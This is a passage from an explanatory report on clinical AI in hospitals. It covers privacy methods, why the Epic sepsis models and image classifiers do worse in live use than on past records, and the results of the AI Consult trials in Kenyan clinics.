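Synthetic data are artificial patient records produced by a generative model trained on real ones. A hospital can give outside developers these records instead of real ones. However, like any other model, the generator can memorise real patients' records and repeat them. Training it with differential privacy limits this but makes the synthetic records less useful. In one study of synthetic health records in the 2025 review, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.68 at an epsilon of 10 and to 0.66 at an epsilon of 1. Alkan and colleagues estimate that careless use of synthetic data can reduce predictive power by up to 30%.

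Running a model on the hospital's own computers avoids sending live patient data to a vendor. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that an American healthcare organisation blocked an AI decision support tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. With an on-site model, that information would have stayed on the organisation's own computers.

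A hospital that runs a model on site has to secure the model and its logs itself, and may have to accept a weaker language model than those vendors host. An on-site model can also reveal memorised training data to anyone who can query it. If it sends queries to an outside model, patient details can still leave the hospital, as they did in the emergency department experiment.

### How far the methods have reached hospitals

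Federated learning is still mostly a research method. Teo, Ting and colleagues (2024) reviewed 612 articles on federated learning in healthcare, published up to August 2023, and found that only 5.2% involved real-life use. Most of the others were proofs of concept.

Newer reviews find more real projects in some fields, but they use different definitions, so a trend is hard to measure. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, from October 2026, classed six of 68 studies as real-world distributed training. Half the studies had split a dataset among simulated hospitals. In *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, from June 2026, nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites. Mir and colleagues found that only a few of the 38 studies they reviewed reported clinical deployment.

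When a federated learning project is called real, it usually means that several hospitals trained a model together, not that doctors use it. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (2026) describes software for training models across German hospitals over the internet, behind their firewalls. It lists earlier projects, including one in which ten hospitals trained a model on MRI scans and a German radiology network described in *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues, 2024). These projects show that hospitals can overcome the technical obstacles to joint training, but not whether the resulting models help patients.

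Differential privacy is even rarer in this research. Seven of the 68 cancer imaging studies used it, and 36 had no protection beyond keeping the records local. Outside medicine, the US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and Apple uses it to collect statistics from phones. Those datasets cover many millions of people, so the added noise distorts the results much less than it would in a hospital with a few thousand records.

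### Privacy against explanation

An explanation reveals more about a model than the prediction alone, and an attacker can use the extra information. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that gradient-based explanations, such as basic saliency maps, can help an attacker work out who was in the training data. Some explanations reveal training data directly, as when a mammography model's explanation includes earlier patients' images from its training set that show similar masses.

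Differential privacy solves part of this problem. Its guarantee covers anything later calculated from the finished model, so a saliency map or a set of curves from a model with an epsilon of 1 falls under the same limit. It doesn't cover explanations that use the original records, such as stored examples, or SHAP when it fills in missing values from real patients. A developer could replace the stored examples with synthetic ones, but the doctor would then be comparing the patient with cases that aren't real.

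### Privacy against audit

Developers often find errors by looking at the records. The Toronto team traced its kidney model's failure to a file format because it could open the images. The pneumonia team could see that someone had coded normal heart rates as zero. In a federated project, one hospital might code normal heart rates as zero while the others record the real rate, and the central team would see only an averaged model that performs slightly worse than it should. With secure aggregation, the team could not tell which hospital had sent the unusual update.

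Federated learning also makes it harder to check for bias. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that the method can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. Finding them requires comparing results across patient groups, and a small hospital may have only a handful of patients in a group. None of the 22 cardiovascular studies explicitly reported such an analysis.

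Every hospital could run the same tests on its own records and share only the results. These should include how each field is coded, how many values are missing, and how many patients in each group the model missed. But small counts can identify people, and adding noise makes the counts unreliable. Suppose a model missed 4 of a hospital's 12 Black patients with sepsis. At an epsilon of 1, the published count could easily be 3 or 5, so the miss rate could appear to be 25% or 42% instead of 33%. Adding the counts from many hospitals gives a steadier figure for the group, but it hides a problem that exists at only one of them. To find such a problem, an auditor needs permission to examine the records inside the hospital.

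## Why do systems that are accurate on past records do worse in live use?

The file format that made the Toronto kidney model fail was easy to correct once the team found it. Other failures are harder to see. They start earlier, when a developer chooses the training data and decides what counts as a case of the disease.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example. Epic Systems, which makes the health record software in many American hospitals, released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022, and outside researchers have tested both. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

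### Version 1 and the doctors' own suspicion

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis prediction model uses logistic regression to give each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100, and updates it several times an hour. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a score threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

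The model's performance looks worse in counts than in percentages. It flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843, which left 183 patients whom an alert might have helped. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flags to find each of these patients.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic defined sepsis. He did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill for it inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, Epic trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes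 miss it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores produced after clinicians had begun to act. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they calculated the model's performance three times, each time counting fewer of its scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
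|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing, probably because its score depends partly on what doctors have already done. For example, a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so the score rises once the order is in the health record. An hour later, the patient's results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. In the records, the model appears to have given an hour's warning, but the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of sepsis cases, an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test came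 before the patient met the criteria.

The doctors' orders probably explain only part of the fall to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early in a stay, the record contains less information and the patient may not look ill yet, so any model would be less accurate. Version 1's AUROC fell further, which suggests that it did depend on the orders.

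Other models could have the same weakness. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity. They had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, but nearly matched the published performance of models that use the full record. The care that staff give a patient evidently reveals a lot about how ill they think the patient is. A model that relies on this can be accurate without giving staff any new information.

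### What version 2 improved

Epic changed several things at once in version 2. It replaced the single formula with a large collection of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It trained the model using Sepsis-3, a standard research definition that requires both signs of a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and failing organs. Each hospital can also retrain the model on its own past patients.

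Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each retrained the model. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
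| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, so the new version is better. The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' orders. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

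The same alert threshold does not suit every hospital. A score of 20 is high enough to raise an alert at Michigan but far below Emory's threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody would have noticed without checking the results against local records. Michigan would also have caught fewer than 60% at 25, the threshold Epic recommends starting with.

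The study may overstate version 2's performance because its alerts were live. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The study would then count the alert as a correct prediction of a case it had helped to create. Version 1 ran silently in the background, so it could not influence doctors' orders in this way. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

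A silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, supports them, since its scores could not influence doctors' orders. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained version 2 on local records and tested it on 198,494 later encounters, where it had an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC depended on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis nationally.

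Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test by Kamran's team. Excluding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not significantly degrade. That is too generous, because a lactate test is often the first sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. In the Michigan data, it was the first such sign in 47% of cases. However, precision improved in the same analysis, so the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

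The overall AUROC of 0.89 also includes many easy comparisons. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and it is easy to score someone with a sprained ankle lower than someone with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, who are the patients a ward doctor needs advice about.

### One patient or one alert?

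A sepsis model scores each patient dozens or hundreds of times, so researchers have to decide what counts as one prediction. Most published figures are per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results both per patient and per prediction for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 of the model with a threshold of 25.

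Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after arriving, and the score crosses the alert threshold at hours 3, 50 and 56. The per-patient method uses only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began, so it counts the patient as a success because of the alert at hour 56 and leaves out the other two alerts. The per-prediction method checks whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, so it counts one true alert and two false ones.

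Many hospitals also mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. If each alert muted repeats for eight hours, the alert at hour 50 would block the one at hour 56, leaving only the two alerts that count as false.

| Method | AUROC | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 24 |
| Per prediction, with muting | 0.53 | Not reported |

Short stays also make the per-patient figure look better, because patients who leave quickly have little time to set off a false alarm. Half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed 6.8 days.

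The per-prediction method has its own faults. In the example, it counts the alert at hour 50 as false, even though the patient developed sepsis ten hours later and a doctor might have found the warning useful. Its results also depend heavily on the time limit. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within four hours, but only four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

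Tuttle's AUROC of 0.62 is also much lower than other per-prediction results. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour limit, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. One reason may be that the Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients. Another may be that Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so an analysis that pools all hours can produce a higher AUROC for a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, even if the model can't distinguish the new arrivals who develop sepsis from those who don't.

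The scores of 0.62 and 0.53 come from one health system and a model that had not been retrained on local data, so they don't show how version 2 performs in general. The same model scored well per patient, at 0.86, which suggests that local retraining was not the main reason for the improvement over version 1.

The better method depends on how the hospital uses alerts. Per-patient figures describe what staff will experience if an alert puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, while per-prediction figures are closer to their experience if a nurse has to respond to each alert. A hospital that mutes alerts should test the model with muting switched on, because the muting rule can hide important alerts.

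### Are the true alerts worth the false ones?

Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale. It starts from the lowest risk of sepsis at which a clinician would want to review a patient, called the risk threshold, or t. A clinician who would review anyone with a risk of at least 10% is willing to do nine unnecessary reviews to find one case. At 20%, the clinician accepts only four. The formula charges for false flags at that rate:

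net benefit = (true flags ÷ patients) − (false flags ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Tuttle and colleagues don't report net benefit, but their per-patient figures are enough to calculate it. Version 2 correctly flagged 650 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 87.6% among the 30,902 stays without sepsis, which gives about 3,832 false flags.

| | Risk threshold of 10% | Risk threshold of 20% |
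|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary reviews accepted per case found | 9 | 4 |
| Credit for 650 true flags | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Charge for 3,832 false flags | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Net benefit | +0.007 | −0.010 |

For every 1,000 stays, the model raises about 20 true flags and 120 false ones. If a clinician would accept nine unnecessary reviews to find one case, the model is as useful as an alarm that finds seven cases with no false flags. If the clinician would accept only four, the false flags outweigh the true ones, and the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off. The true and false flags balance at a risk threshold of 14.5%, which equals the model's PPV. When alerts are counted per prediction instead of per stay, there are 24 false alerts for each true one, and the balance point is only 4%.

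The same model, with the same AUROC, can be useful in one hospital and harmful in another that has fewer nurses to spare. Dutta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own data. They found a net benefit only at low risk thresholds, where false alarms do little harm, and the PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

A system can have a positive net benefit without helping patients. The formula counts a true flag in full even if the doctor had already started treatment, and half of the true flags in Tuttle's study came less than about two hours before sepsis began. Only a study of patients' outcomes can show whether such short notice helps them.

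### Hospitals have different patients

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The most common cause is moving the model to another hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside tests of Epic's models. It includes separate results for version 1 of the sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

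The two hospitals with the worst results had the most sepsis, at about 12% of stays, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the best results. How common sepsis is doesn't by itself change the AUROC, so the kind of patient probably made the difference. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Many very sick patients without sepsis have a fast pulse and abnormal blood results, which makes it harder to pick out the patients with sepsis. Version 2 showed the same pattern inside a single health system in Dutta's study, where its per-prediction AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

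Patel and colleagues compared the pooled results with the figures Epic had published. The sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models all did worse than published. The gap was small for the readmission model, which scored 0.70 against Epic's 0.73, but larger for the end-of-life model, which scored 0.76 against 0.89. The model that predicts sudden deterioration did about as well as Epic had reported.

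*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested another vendor's product in two children's emergency departments and found that it predicted less well than the vendor had reported. The researchers point to differences in local routines and record-keeping as well as in patients. If nurses at one hospital record a temperature every hour and nurses at another record it once a shift, the model will receive different data for the same child.

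A model can also stay accurate in a new health system. Duke University's hospitals developed Sepsis Watch, and Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of a different health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites. Sepsis models do best in emergency departments, so this result doesn't show how Sepsis Watch would perform on a cancer ward. It does show that accuracy doesn't always fall, and that a hospital can't predict the size of any fall from the developer's own figures.

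A model that suits a hospital at first may not suit it for long, because the hospital's patients and practices change.

### Shortcuts in images

Image models can learn shortcuts, which are patterns that have nothing to do with a disease but happen to accompany it in the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They tested the networks on new images from both places and on images from Indiana.

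The network trained on both sets had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. More surprisingly, it also did worse on the Mount Sinai and NIH images separately, with AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.733.

In about three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the mixture's AUROC, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. A network that scores every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image will rank all those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.861.

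The team trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But the network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image, so covering the markers would not have solved the problem.

The team then tested the explanation directly by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place, and changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two places.

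| Pneumonia in the training images | AUROC on new images from the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better in the developers' own test and worse elsewhere. The Indiana results are imprecise because the images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the growing gap is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

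Training and testing at one hospital doesn't remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Some shortcuts go undetected even in external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show the tube. A network that has learned to find tubes could do well at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. But in an emergency department, it could miss the patients in danger, who don't have a tube yet.

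### The wrong target

A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. American health systems use software to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but need is hard to measure, so they trained the model to predict each patient's future healthcare costs.

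Cost is a plausible measure of need because sicker people usually cost more to treat, but it understates the need of people with poor access to care, who cost less than others who are just as ill. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $5,000. A model that ranks need by predicted cost will rank the second patient as less needy, even if it predicts both costs perfectly.

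In the United States, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the model on more records would not have exposed the fault if the testers still checked its predictions against costs. They had to compare its scores with a separate measure of health. A hospital buying a model should therefore ask exactly what it predicts and which patients that measure would miss.

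Version 1 of the sepsis model had a similar flaw, because a billing code is a poor measure of sepsis. Version 2 has a milder one. Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to health records, counts only patients who received a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never suspect sepsis in a patient who has it, the patient is recorded as not having it, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. The published tests therefore can't show whether version 2 finds the patients whom doctors miss completely, who would benefit most from it.

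### Unequal performance across groups

The same gap in the definition affects checks for bias. Wong and colleagues compared version 2's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no sign of a disadvantage beyond that. In Tuttle's study, the model caught 63% of cases in white patients, 60% in Black patients and 59% in Asian patients. These rates are similar, given the small number of cases in the last two groups. The results are reassuring only if doctors recognise sepsis equally well in every group. If doctors overlook it more often in Black patients, those cases will be missing from the figures for both the doctors and the model.

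Age made a much larger difference in the Boston hospitals:

| Age | Cases of sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

With one threshold for everyone, the model missed about two-thirds of the cases in young adults and flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. The overall sensitivity of 62% describes neither group well. The hospital could set a lower threshold for young patients and a higher one for older patients, as with women and men in the heart attack study. That would balance the errors, but it would not make the model better at identifying which older patients have sepsis.

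### Information that comes too late

Past records contain information that is not yet available when a system makes a prediction in live use. A blood sample taken at 8:00 may reach the laboratory at 8:30 and produce a result that doctors can see at 10:00. If the database stores the result under 8:00, a test on past records will let the model use it two hours before doctors could see it. Discharge codes and notes written later cause the same problem on a larger scale. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends that testers reconstruct the record as it stood at each prediction, since the final values in the database may differ from the earlier ones.

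The AUROC of 0.87 in the first row of Kamran's table includes scores that the model produced after patients had already met the criteria for sepsis, when no prediction was needed. Someone who saw only that figure would think version 1 was an excellent model.

Correct timestamps would not have solved the other problem with version 1, which was its use of antibiotic orders. An order is already in the record when the model uses it, so a check for late information will find nothing wrong. A test like Kamran's can detect this problem, although a doctor may have been worried for some time before ordering anything.

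Information can also be missing because nobody has collected it yet. Version 2 needs a complete blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores without one. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before their blood count was ready. These patients made up 10% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At Michigan, the 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining 70%, so the model gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. Doctors had probably recognised sepsis in many of the excluded patients on arrival. But a hospital with a slow laboratory will get less from the model than the published sensitivity suggests, and retraining the model will not fix the delay.

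## Do patients fare better when clinicians use these systems?

An accurate prediction improves a patient's health only if it changes a clinician's decision, the new decision improves the patient's care, and that care changes the course of the illness. Studies can therefore separately measure the system's accuracy, clinicians' decisions, the quality of care, and patients' health. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) sorts the evidence in much this way and doesn't assume that a gain at one level causes a gain at the next.

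### Where a gain can disappear

Suppose that 30 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a condition, and a system with a sensitivity of 80% flags 24 of them. Doctors already suspect the condition in 16 of the 24. They act on 5 of the other 8 flags, and treatment prevents a serious complication in one of those 5 patients, or one in 1,000 of the hospital's patients.

If the developer raised the sensitivity to 90%, the system would flag 27 patients instead of 24. If the same proportion of flagged patients benefited, that would spare only about one more patient in every 8,000. The hospital might gain more by getting doctors to act on the flags they ignore.

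Accuracy can also drop before anyone makes a decision, when someone describes the case to the model. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios. When members of the public described the same scenarios to the models in their own words, the figure fell below 34.5%, and they did no better than a group without AI. Clinicians describe cases better than the public does, but a model's score on tidy cases is still a poor guide to its accuracy when a busy clinician types in the notes.

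### AI Consult and the 2025 study

The fullest attempt to trace one system's effects from clinicians' decisions to patients' health comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice. In early 2024 Penda gave its officers a language model that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice.

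The second version of this tool, AI Consult, runs in the background. Whenever an officer finishes a field in the health record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice.

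In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the officer had AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
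|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and a treatment error in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that these high error rates and the unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. The raters' disagreements support that worry, since two raters judging the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

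The raters also saw only the written record. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the other officers. The other officers may have asked some questions without writing them down, so AI Consult may have prevented fewer history-taking errors than it seemed to.

The results also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, visits ended with an unresolved serious (red) alert nearly as often as in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing officers its alerts. Errors in diagnosis and treatment did not fall significantly. Penda then coached the officers, told each one how they ranked against colleagues, and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reductions of 16% and 13% come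 from this second period, so they measure the combined effect of the software and the campaign.

Correct advice can fail to help a patient, as it did for an infant who died after coming to a clinic early in the rollout with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. At that time the alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

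Penda called patients eight days after their visits to ask how they felt. In the AI Consult group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and more than 60% of patients did not answer.

Even with more answers, the calls might have been a poor test of care. Patients whose medicines the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Someone with a cold may be content with an antibiotic they didn't need, so a tool that stops such prescriptions could improve care but make patients less satisfied.

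### The randomised trial

A mostly different team then ran a trial of patients' health in 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The team randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

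Research assistants made follow-up calls after 3 and 14 days, and six family physicians decided whether the treatment had failed. None of them knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

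Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77).

The two figures can point in opposite directions if the groups saw their patients in different places. Suppose a tool reduces failures in both of two invented clinics, but most of the patients who get it attend the clinic where failures are common:

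| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better within each clinic but worse when the clinics are combined. The Kenyan groups were uneven, with 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other at the Zimmerman clinic, but 90 and 585 at Pipeline. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is the most likely cause. Adjusting for officers may also matter, because it stops a few officers with many failures from dominating the result.

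The adjusted figure is the better guide because it comes closer to comparing patients in the same clinic. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, with a central estimate of five fewer. The trial therefore did not establish whether AI Consult helps patients or makes no difference. If the software does prevent five failures per 1,000 visits, it would be well worth its cost of $0.04 a visit.

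Agweyu and colleagues planned for a failure rate of 2% without AI Consult, and the rate was 2.0%, although they partly attribute the imprecision to a lower rate than they expected. The plan's weakness was its assumption that the tool would halve failures. On the trial's other assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would have taken more than 50,000 patients. Detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, could take more than 100,000, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

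Other factors may have hidden part of a real benefit. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some comparison officers access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some comparison officers may have already used AI Consult for weeks before it started. In that rollout, officers with AI Consult gradually came to make fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared. If that improvement lasted, the comparison group would have made fewer mistakes than officers who had never used the tool.

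### Better notes and better decisions

The trial found a clear improvement in the written record. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for each of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's announcement presents this as better clinical decision-making.

The evidence that AI Consult improved officers' notes is stronger than the evidence that it improved their decisions. The software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, though, so the raters' higher scores may partly reflect GPT-4o's own text. The advantage mostly disappeared in measures of what officers did. Officers handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of the feverish patients they assessed with AI Consult and 46% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also did no better with it at prescribing malaria drugs,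 starting treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosing malnutrition in children.

The one sign of a change in prescribing was that antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, which is more than the software cost to run. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so the result needs confirming.

### What 1,000 red alerts showed

The physicians on the panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and did not follow it in the remaining 232.

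The panel thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The officer ignored the advice in at most 232 of those, and so followed some or all of it in at least 484. Little of the advice was unsafe, so most of these officers had presumably followed only part of a sound recommendation. For example, an officer might order the suggested test but keep an unnecessary antibiotic.

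This review probably overstates how safe the tool is, because it covers only cases in which GPT-4o flagged a serious problem. It would miss a case in which an officer chose a dangerous treatment and the software showed green.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports less reassuring results from an earlier evaluation of AI Consult. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine, and clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice. Clinicians adopted harmful advice more readily than helpful advice. This is worrying alongside the red-alert finding that officers often left out part of the good advice, although the two studies sampled different kinds of output.

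### Trials of prediction tools

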